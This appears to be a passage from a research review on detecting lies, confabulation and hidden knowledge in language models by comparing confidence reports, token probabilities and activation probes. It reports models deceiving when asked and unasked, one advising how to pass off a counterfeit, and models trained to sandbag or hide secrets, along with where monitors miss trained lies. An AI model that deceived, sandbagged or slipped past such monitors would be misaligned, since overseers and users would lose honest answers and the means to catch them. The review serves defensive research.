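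They call it confabulation when the answer is confidently wrong but the probe is undecided. The Sting example would count as confabulation if the probe had put the chance of "yes" at 0.45, because the activations would not firmly favor either answer and so the model's answer would not contradict them.

Heterogeneity means that different readouts work better on different groups of questions. For example, a model's answers might be reliable in chemistry, where the probe is inconclusive, but unreliable in biology, where the probe is conclusive. A gap between the two readouts would then reflect little more than the question's subject.

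Confident contradictions between the probe and the answer were rare on two of the three question sets. The third, CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims, produced many of them, as well as many cases in which the probe was wrong.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. For example, on 100 questions about which a model has little information, a probe might give its preferred answers a 55% chance and be right 55 times, while the model gives its own answers a 90% chance and is right 50 times. The probe is more accurate and its confidence is far from the model's, but the activations did not encode a confident correct answer that the model withheld. GPT-J fitted this description fairly well. Its probes were well calibrated on all three question sets, while its answers were reasonably calibrated on only one.

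Unlike the models' answers, the probes also benefited from labelled training examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its accuracy was 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe's on one set, 4.0 higher on another, and 1.7 lower on the third.

GPT2-XL and GPT-J are far weaker than current models, so the categories are more useful today than the frequencies. Later work suggests that confident errors on familiar facts are fairly common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly, and found that 10% to 40% exceeded the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Neither study uses a probe to establish that the model has the right answer, so their figures are not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues'.

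In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B could reach the right answers to factual questions when the phrasing, instructions and sampling settings were varied without adding hints. With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one variation. They call these errors semantic illusions, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's.

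A semantic illusion is a serious problem for the third premise because it resembles a lie. In both cases, the model gives a false answer although it can produce the true one. Evidence that the model contains the truth is therefore not enough to establish deception. The overseer also needs some sign of why the model didn't give the true answer.

Another 36% of the wrong answers stayed wrong under every variation. Kim and colleagues call these confabulations, a word Liu and colleagues use differently. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining 4%. Across the study, detectors that relied on what the model wrote about its own certainty did worst on confabulations, and those that used internal states did best.

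### What a user's follow-up does to the readouts

Readouts can also diverge during an ordinary conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions and then received one of four follow-up messages. The researcher trained the probe to predict correctness from the model's first answers and did not retrain it afterwards. The table gives the average change in each readout on a scale from 0 to 1.

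| The user's message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Disputes it and offers a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disputes it and offers the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Simply asking the model to answer again moved its stated confidence and the probe score 0.25 further in opposite directions. Nobody had interfered with the model, and only 5 of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

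The probe score rose whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. It rose by 0.38 when the answer stayed wrong after the repeated request, and by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the user's correct one. After the user offered a false answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while P(True)'s stayed at about 0.86.

Only this model showed this exact pattern. Stated confidence did not fall across all four messages in any other model family, and the probe's rise on persistent errors held up on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B and, with some support, Llama-3-8B. The other models' readouts also disagreed, but in different ways. A baseline would therefore not transfer reliably from first answers to later ones in a conversation, or from one model to another.

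### Fabrications and what text alone can reveal

A model can state high confidence in something it made up. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models how confident they were in factual answers and in fabrications, such as a description of a syndrome with a made-up name. The models reported higher confidence in the fabrications. As a measure of accuracy, their confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Other studies found values above 0.5 on TriviaQA, where the questions have real answers, so whether high confidence suggests a right or wrong answer can depend on the kind of question.

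Mason and Anand argue that someone who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell knowledge from fabrication. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. But a model whose reply depends only on the question has the same reply probabilities in both cases. If honesty means giving the right reply at least 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion and decline to answer with at least 90% probability each, which is impossible.

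The second argument is that training cannot teach the model to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't if the reviewer cannot look up the study. The reviewer sees the same text in both cases and so gives the same reward. Adding a second reviewer who sees only the first one's output does not help, because that output contains no new information.

The proofs are correct, but their assumptions are restrictive. The proofs hold the model fixed while the world changes, but a model trained in a world that contains the study might have read about it and so have different weights. The argument about extra reviewers also assumes that they can't ask the model more questions, so it doesn't rule out drawing more samples or asking about the answer in a new conversation.

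Mason and Anand recommend exporting the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token. This entropy detected fabrications with an AUROC of 0.757, but it failed on citations because the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore be more likely to flag a real reference than an invented one.

### Misconceptions and the DECK scheme

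A model that has learned a common misconception tends to repeat it. If it answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, all the answers fall into one group and semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured this effect on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular false beliefs. With Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, P(True) 0.64 and a probe 0.94. Across the four models they compared this way, semantic entropy ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes from 0.80 to 0.94. Internal readouts had no advantage on three standard question sets, where P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on Qwen2-7B, about the same as a simple classifier on the activations.

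We would also expect a lie to produce a confident, repeated answer with a low probe score, as in the treaty example. Misconceptions are therefore among the innocent causes most likely to mislead an overseer who compares the two readouts.

The probe results also have limits. Cho and colleagues trained their probes on labelled TruthfulQA answers and tested them on answers from the dataset rather than on text the models had written. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones. Using such a probe outside its training domain would create gaps between readouts even when the model's answers were honest and correct.

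Tan, Sun and colleagues studied repeated errors more generally in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On these errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The AUROC of probes tested on the dataset they were trained on was also lower, at 0.75 to 0.86 compared with 0.86 to 0.96. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the errors that sampling cannot detect make up a larger share of their total. A check by a different model can catch some of these.

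Adding token probability gives the four types of wrong answer after which Chauhan named the DECK scheme.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: a different confident error each time | Entrenched: the same confident error each time |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: a different hesitant error each time | Knotted: the same hesitant error each time |

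Token probability and sampling consistency disagree on Drift and Knotted errors, both of which can occur without deception or tampering. Chauhan tested three models on four question sets and compared the best token-probability score with the best consistency score. The two scores gave different verdicts on 21% to 42% of wrong answers. These readouts therefore routinely disagree on honest errors.

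Entrenched errors, which in this scheme include lies, produce no such gap. On questions without an answer, 62% to 72% of the models' responses were classed as entrenched errors. The share in each cell of the grid depends on the cutoffs, though, and fitting them differently changed some shares by up to 12 percentage points.

### Innocent and hostile causes of the same gap

A mistake earlier in the text can also make a probe disagree with the output. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic chains, the probe detected planted mistakes with an AUROC that was on average 0.41 higher than that of measures based on token probabilities. A forged tool result might have a similar effect.

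Other innocent causes also have hostile counterparts that could produce much the same readings.

| Readings | Innocent cause | Hostile or deceptive cause | A check that might separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, low score from a truth probe | A misconception, a semantic illusion, or a probe outside its training domain | The model is deceiving the user | Ask about the answer in a new conversation; test the probe on similar clean questions |
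| Low stated confidence, high token probability | The user has asked the question again | Someone has lowered the stated figure | Use a baseline from the same turn; compare the displayed text with the server's copy |
| High token probability, but other samples differ | The model is choosing among several plausible answers | Someone has replaced the displayed answer | Compare the displayed text with the server's copy |
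| Confident answer, but a probe signals faulty context | An earlier arithmetic slip | A forged document or tool result | Check the context against its source |

A disagreement score cannot make these distinctions by itself, but it can reduce the number of cases that need checking by removing the part of a gap that is normal for the question and the conversation.

### Building a disagreement score

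The simplest score is a raw difference, such as stated confidence minus the probe score. A better one measures how far a readout is from the value predicted from the other readouts. An overseer could build it in four steps.

1. Collect answers that are free of known interference. They should include honest mistakes, because a baseline made only from correct answers would make every mistake look suspicious.
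2. Fit a formula that predicts one readout from the others. The formula can also include ordinary influences such as the topic, the length of the answer and the turn in the conversation.
3. On a separate batch of trusted answers, subtract the predicted value from the observed one. The result is the residual. Record its standard deviation, s.
4. For each new answer, divide the residual by s and raise an alarm if the result is beyond a chosen threshold.

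With stated confidence and token probability as the predictors, the score for a probe is

expected probe score = a + b × stated confidence + c × token probability

disagreement score = (observed probe score − expected probe score) / s

*Not One Belief* uses this kind of adjustment to test whether answer length explains the fall in stated confidence. After the researcher removed the part that length could predict, confidence still fell by 0.13 on average, so length was not the cause.

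The residual behaves differently from a raw difference. Stated confidence and the probe score are again in standard deviations, and r is their correlation. If stated confidence is x, the expected probe score is r × x, and s is √(1 − r²). The next table applies this to the treaty example and to an invented hard question on which both readouts are low. It shows the raw difference divided by its normal spread, √(2 − 2r), so that all three scores are in standard deviations.

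| Case | Stated confidence | Probe alone | r | Difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | +0.5 | −4.0 | 0.60 | −5.0 | −5.4 |
| Hard question | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.60 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Treaty | +0.5 | −4.0 | 0.086 | −3.3 | −4.1 |
| Hard question | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.086 | 0.0 | −2.8 |

At a correlation of 0.60, comparing the readouts is useful. The treaty answer stands out more than it does on the probe score alone. The hard question no longer looks alarming, because its low stated confidence makes its low probe score less surprising.

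The lower correlation comes from the Qwen2.5 audit. At this correlation, stated confidence predicts almost nothing about the probe score, so the residual is almost the same as the probe score. The raw difference does worse than the probe alone on the treaty answer because it adds the unrelated variation in stated confidence. When two readouts are nearly independent on clean answers, the overseer may as well use the better one.

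The score also depends on which readout the formula predicts. At r = 0.60, predicting stated confidence from the probe gives the treaty answer a score of 3.6 instead of −5.4, so the overseer has to choose in advance which readout to predict.

With labelled examples of deception or tampering, an overseer can train a classifier on all the readouts instead. Liu and colleagues built a simple combination for judging correctness:

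combined probability = λ × probe's probability + (1 − λ) × model's probability

With λ chosen using 500 examples per dataset, the combination beat the probe in four of six tests. On science questions, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%.

A raw difference between two readouts always counts both, even if one is unhelpful, whereas a trained combination can give the unhelpful one little weight. Asad and colleagues found that a low belief report alone detected deception better than commitment minus belief in all four of their main comparisons. Both reports tended to be lower on deceptive answers, so subtracting one from the other cancelled part of the signal. They also tested a standardised difference between stated confidence and token probability, but deception did not consistently raise or lower it.

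A trained combination depends on the examples used to train it, so weights that work for a model instructed to lie may be wrong for an edited answer. The residual does not require examples of tampering or deception, so it can flag new kinds of interference, but it also flags any unfamiliar harmless cause.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 deceptive answers and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

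More generally, if p is the share of deceptive answers, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms in this example to be real. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were deceptive, the original detector would raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 would be real.

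The best threshold also depends on how rare the bad cases are. Chauhan, like Goel and colleagues, uses Youden's rule, which picks the threshold with the largest value of c − f (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate), regardless of that rarity. The detector above scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the rule selects it over a stricter setting that catches 60% with 0.5% false alarms and scores 0.595. But an overseer with time for only 100 reviews would probably prefer the stricter setting, which would raise about 110 alarms, 60 of them real.

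Goel and colleagues also consider a threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores. This sets the false-alarm rate at about 1% and requires no hostile examples. It does require many clean ones, because only five of 500 clean answers would score above the threshold.

The false-alarm rate may also change after deployment. For example, if 10% of clean answers follow a user's pushback and set off the alarm 30% of the time, and the rest set it off 2.2% of the time, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If pushback becomes twice as common, the rate rises to 7.8%, even though the detector and the model are the same. Including the turn in the baseline, or setting separate thresholds for different kinds of conversation, can help account for this change.

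An overseer with a fixed budget can rank answers by suspicion score and review the highest. Mason and Anand simulated this with 200 questions, half of them designed to elicit fabrications, and replaced any fabrication found in review with a refusal. Without review, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Reviewing the 10% with the most suspicious token entropy raised this to 81.7%, compared with 79.2% when they selected by length. Their reviewers had far more to find than they would if only 1% of answers were deceptive.

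False alarms do more harm if the system responds to them automatically. When Goel and colleagues' probe raised an alarm, telling the model to recheck its work made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the least suspicious probe score worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it fixed four wrong answers and didn't make any correct ones wrong.

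## What the readouts show when the model itself deceives

The second premise holds only if deception changes some readouts and leaves others unchanged. Asad and colleagues tested this on the open models Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They compared belief reports, commitment reports, P(True) and token probability on deceptive answers and on the models' other answers.

### Lies on request

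Every prompt ended with the same two confidence questions. Only the instruction before them changed.

| Condition | What the instruction requests |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer, after step-by-step reasoning |
| Persuasive | A correct answer, delivered as persuasively as possible |
| Plain falsehood | An incorrect answer, stated plainly |
| Credible falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest |
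| Inflated falsehood | The same, with maximum certainty and the highest confidence category the model can justify |

The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical scenarios, each with two options. The models almost never deceived on these unless instructed to say something false, so these scenarios show the effect of that instruction fairly cleanly. DeceptionBench (300 scenarios) and MASK (334 items) put the model under pressure or give it a motive to mislead, and deception was common on both even under the neutral instruction. GPT-5 Nano, which labelled the answers, flagged 47% of Qwen's DeceptionBench answers and 57% of GLM's as deceptive. On MASK, it flagged 27% of Qwen's and 22% of GLM's. GPT-OSS deceived much less, at 11% on DeceptionBench and 8% on MASK.

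A majority of human annotators agreed with GPT-5 Nano on 94% of the answers it labeled deceptive. Three other models given the same rubric agreed with GPT-5 Nano on 70% to 82% of 600 answers. But GPT-5 Nano relied partly on the written reasoning for evidence of an attempt to mislead, so the study probably undercounts deception that does not appear in that reasoning.

Asking a model for a falsehood lowered its reported belief more than its reported commitment. On ThoughtCrime, replacing the neutral instruction with the plain falsehood instruction lowered Qwen's belief report by 0.81 and its commitment report by 0.54. Across all models, benchmarks and falsehood conditions, average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while average commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.85.

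The highest commitment in that range came from the demand for maximum certainty, which raised Qwen's commitment to its ThoughtCrime falsehoods from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief in them fell from 0.07 to 0.05. In 37 of 47 comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, annotators judged the answer with higher reported commitment more likely to influence them.

Training can have a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. The examples contained no instructions to deceive and no confidence reports. After this training, commitment under the neutral instruction rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while average belief hardly changed. Among DeceptionBench answers that were deceptive both before and after training, the share in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%.

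### Deception that nobody requested

A model instructed to be wrong may report low belief only because it is following the instruction. The neutral condition avoids this problem. The table gives the average belief reports for Qwen and GLM in that condition.

| Model and benchmark | Belief: other answers | Belief: deceptive | Commitment: other answers | Commitment: deceptive | Gap: other answers | Gap: deceptive |
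|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.56 | −0.07 | +0.21 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.46 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.11 | +0.31 |

The average gap between commitment and belief was positive on deceptive answers and negative on the others. DeepSeek-R1 had the same pattern, though its gap on deceptive DeceptionBench answers was only 0.02. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced too few usable deceptive answers for a reliable comparison.

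One of Qwen's answers shows why a low belief report can be hard to interpret. The prompt cast the model as a salesperson who had to make customers believe that a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. Qwen recommended describing the item's look and craftsmanship without naming a brand, so that buyers would infer the rest. It gave this answer a belief of 0.05 and a commitment of 0.75. But a sales strategy isn't straightforwardly true or false, so the 0.05 could mean that the description misleads, that the advice is wrong to give, or that the belief question doesn't suit this kind of answer. Belief is easier to interpret on MASK, where each item comes with a true statement to check against. Belief also fell sharply there, so a poorly suited question is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

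### Asking again in a new conversation

The researchers also ran the follow-up test suggested for the treaty example, asking each model about its finished answer in a new conversation. For Qwen and GPT-OSS, belief in the falsehoods requested in ThoughtCrime was still about 0.05. On the other two benchmarks, removing the instruction usually raised belief in requested falsehoods, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. In the tests of unrequested deception, Qwen and GLM's average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for their deceptive answers, depending on the benchmark, and 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

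The same data give a rough idea of how an alarm would perform if an overseer flagged every answer that the model, when asked again, placed in the lowest of the ten belief categories.

| Model and benchmark | Deceptive answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen, MASK | 69% | 6% |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 26% | 4% |
| GLM, MASK | 60% | 8% |

If 100 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detection and false-alarm rates for Qwen on MASK would produce 69 correct alarms and 594 false ones. Such alarms are useful for choosing which answers to review, but far too unreliable to trigger an automatic response.

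Low belief on a second look shows that the model can tell the answer is bad when it evaluates the text, but not that it made this judgment while writing. Asad and colleagues looked for signs of the judgment during writing with a probe trained on activations from Qwen and GPT-OSS as they judged whether a response was deceptive. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on that task. The researchers then applied it to activations from the original writing of paired answers, one deceptive and one not. It scored the deceptive answer higher in 66% to 69% of pairs, but roughly a quarter to a half of random directions in the activations did at least as well. A monitor that reads activations only during writing might therefore miss deception that a follow-up question would reveal.

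### Low belief against the gap

The next table compares six scores as detectors of deception that nobody had requested. The entries are AUROCs.

| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
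| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Commitment minus P(True) | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief ranked first in every column, but it clearly beat the gap only for Qwen on DeceptionBench. For GLM, the two scores differed by about 0.01, well within the margin of error.

On DeceptionBench, Qwen's average belief was 0.46 lower on deceptive answers than on the others. Average commitment was also 0.18 lower, so taking the gap between the two reduced the difference to 0.28. The gap also changes with tone. On Qwen's non-deceptive MASK answers, it moved from −0.08 under the neutral instruction to about zero under the persuasive one, even though the persuasive instruction includes an explicit request for a correct answer. An overseer who took a baseline from plainly worded answers would therefore find honest, persuasive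 answers slightly suspicious.

The comparison between stated confidence and token probability did worse. The researchers used commitment as the stated confidence and standardised both readouts against non-deceptive neutral answers. When models deceived without being asked to, the average difference between the readouts ranged from −0.54 for Qwen to +0.80 for GPT-OSS, so no single threshold could work for both. Demanding maximum certainty raised the same score by 0.5 to 3.5 on answers that were deceptive either way, so the score was more sensitive to that demand than to deception. Using belief instead of commitment would probably give a better score, but most of its signal would come from belief. For example, Qwen's average token probability on DeceptionBench was 0.56 on deceptive answers and 0.58 on others.

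In the new conversation, GLM's P(True) on MASK averaged 0.78 for deceptive answers and 0.90 for the others, while its belief averaged 0.29 and 0.78. The gap between the two readouts was therefore 0.49 on deceptive answers and 0.12 on the others. The gap is larger on deceptive answers almost entirely because of the belief report, so it is less informative than it appears.

Deception moved some of these readouts much more than others, as the second premise requires. But the belief report was unusual compared with its own normal level, so an overseer could notice this without a second readout. Belief reports also fail on some backdoored models, which assign high belief to their false answers.

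### Reading which answer a model recognises

A model that misleads in its answer could also mislead in its belief report. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes the Probe of Internal Recognition, a readout that does not depend on a report. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method in which an examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

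The probe works on multiple-choice questions.

1. Give the model a question with its options, and record the activations xⱼ at the last token of each option j.
2. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each, subtract the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one. The average of these differences is the recognition direction, w.
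3. For a new question, score each option by how far its activations point along that direction: rⱼ = xⱼ · w. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.
4. Compare that option with the one the model actually gave:

divergence = (highest score among the options) − (score of the option given)

Suppose the scores for four options are 1.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The divergence is 0 if the model answers with the first option and 1.8 if it answers with the third. On a question the model has learned nothing about, the scores might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so even the lowest-scoring option would give a divergence of only 0.2.

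The divergence is also a disagreement score, but it compares two answers instead of two confidence levels. This avoids much of the trouble with scales, because both numbers come from the same readout and the other options provide a baseline for that question. If a topic raises the scores of all four options equally, the divergence doesn't change.

Dingeto first instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe recovered the hidden answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy. On questions whose answers the models did not know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

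When a model lies on a two-option task, a probe can find the correct answer without reading the model's knowledge, by detecting which answer the model is about to give and choosing the other one. A simple probe scored 0.985 this way, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The recognition probe still worked under the same conditions. The model also seems to use what this probe reads, since adding the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

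Training on ten known questions gave an accuracy of 0.82 on Gemma 2 9B, and training on 160 did no better. A direction fitted on one question set also worked on others, with a drop of at most 0.05. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

The harder cases are models trained to sandbag, or perform badly on purpose. Dingeto trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the probe recovered its hidden answers with an accuracy of 0.85. Dingeto also tested two versions built by another team. The probe's accuracy was 0.93 on a password-locked version, which hid its ability unless the prompt contained a password, and 0.90 on a version trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's responses on hazardous topics. Its accuracy was only 0.63 on a model that sandbagged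 by imitating a weaker one.

Recovering an answer from a model known to be hiding it is easier than detecting the hiding. To test detection, Dingeto measured how well the divergence separated wrong answers to questions the model knew from answers to questions it did not know. Dingeto took the recognition direction from a checkpoint of the model saved before the modification. The comparison detector used only the model's outward behaviour, including its confidence in the option it gave.

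| Model | Internal readout | Output-based detector | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

Adding the output-based detector raised the AUROC by 0.037 on the password-locked model and by 0.051 on the circuit-broken one. These gains support using several readouts more directly than the gap between commitment and belief does. They came from training a combination, which could learn how much to weight each source.

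The output-based detector did well on these two models because they gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Dingeto examined what happens when that clue disappears by instructing Gemma 2 9B to deceive and comparing its false answers with honest answers to the same known questions. As the model's confidence in its false answers rose, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95.

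This result is close to the invented treaty example, in which the model confidently gives a false answer while its activations favour the truth. It is the best evidence so far for the second premise, although it comes from one model under one kind of instruction. An internal readout adds more when the lie is confident than when it is hesitant, because a confident lie looks normal in the output but abnormal in the readout, while hesitation is already visible in the output.

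However, a semantic illusion could also make the recognised option differ from the one given, without any deception. In a semantic illusion, a model gets a question wrong although it can produce the right answer. The detection test in the table compared hidden knowledge with missing knowledge, so it does not measure how often these honest errors would trigger a false alarm.

The method also needs candidate answers. Dingeto partly removed this limit by sampling answers from the model and treating the distinct ones as options. On TriviaQA, this version used the highest recognition score instead of the divergence and separated hidden knowledge from missing knowledge with an AUROC of 0.776. The detector in the table needs the earlier checkpoint, which usually only the developer has, not an outside auditor.

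The probe cannot detect knowledge that training has removed. After an unlearning procedure on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never learned. The probe can therefore help check whether a developer has really removed hazardous knowledge, but a low divergence does not show that an answer is true. The probe also does not work on a model trained specifically to defeat it.

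### From prompted lies to trained ones

Most lie detectors have done best on lies that researchers requested in the prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests whether these detectors also work on models trained to lie.

The first difficulty was finding models that really lie. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may come to treat the claim as true, or it may produce the words as a reflex. It isn't lying in either case, because it isn't asserting something it treats as false. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

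They therefore trained 13 of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each describes its secret in its written reasoning and denies it in its answer. One type assumes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when the user asks, it says it has no information about their gender. To check that this belief had spread beyond the training examples, the researchers used new tasks that depended on it only indirectly. The model based on the later Qwen version acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, and the one based on the earlier version did so in 60%. On 94% of new problems, the models trained to do badly at mathematics discussed doing so in their reasoning.

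The researchers acknowledge a circularity here. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so they could only study models whose lies were visible somewhere, in this case in their reasoning.

They tested four detectors. The first is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer. The second is a probe based on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The third asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and probes the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The fourth asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of its answers. The table gives medians for the last three detectors, which do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of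 lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-deceptive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse. The judge still reached 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. The labels in the confidence study by Asad and colleagues may have a similar bias, since GPT-5 Nano also read the reasoning.

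Some of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions would raise an alarm, but those thresholds worked poorly on questions about a model's secrets. The two probes did equally well on trained lies when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. An overseer with some relevant labelled examples could recover part of the loss by moving the threshold.

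Training is also not the only cause of the drop. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the honest-or-deceptive probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance in balanced accuracy. They may be poor at detecting this sort of lie. The did-you-lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is a more likely explanation for its drop.

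These results look worse than Dingeto's, but the two studies measured different things. Dingeto's models hid facts about the world, and the true answer was always among the options. Cooney and colleagues' models lied about themselves, and the probes had no list of candidate answers to compare. Dingeto's detection figure of 0.718 for the Gemma model trained with a trigger is also close to the 0.75 that both probes reached on trained lies. A probe may well be able to read a hidden fact but have trouble detecting that the model is hiding it.

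Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. On GLM 5.1, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Cooney and colleagues conclude that this is good enough for one of several tools in an audit, but not for a confident claim that a model lacks a particular hidden goal. They also found a mistake in the threshold code released with the 2025 probes. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

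### Training data and kinds of deception

Probes did better in a more recent study, *Telling FIBS*, which trained them on as many as 152,980 examples and tested them on agents that sabotage tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either the agent's own report or a monitor based on Kimi K3. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe beat the Kimi monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points. So the advantage that self-reports had over other readouts in the confidence study does not hold in every setting.

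*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of the variation in probe performance to the instructions used to produce the training examples. Using separate probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved detection by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. Earlier detectors sometimes flagged harmless creative writing.

Deception without false statements is a particular problem for probes that separate true statements from false ones. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions the assumption behind using such probes to detect deception. Qwen's advice about the counterfeit illustrates the problem. A product description could accurately praise the stitching, mention no brand and still leave the buyer with a false belief, and a truth probe would have no false sentence to detect.

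*AgentDecept*, the benchmark of misleading reports by AI agents, includes results for probes aimed at false claims, concealment and equivocation. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.979 for false claims alone. At a threshold allowing 2% false alarms, it caught 36% of deceptive runs, compared with 57% for false claims. Most of the deceptive runs involved false claims, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it detected concealment and equivocation.

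### Do deception probes measure uncertainty?

A model may be less certain of its next words when it lies. If a deception probe detected only that uncertainty, comparing it with token probability would be pointless, because both would measure the same thing. The probe would also flag hard questions, where a model can be uncertain without lying.

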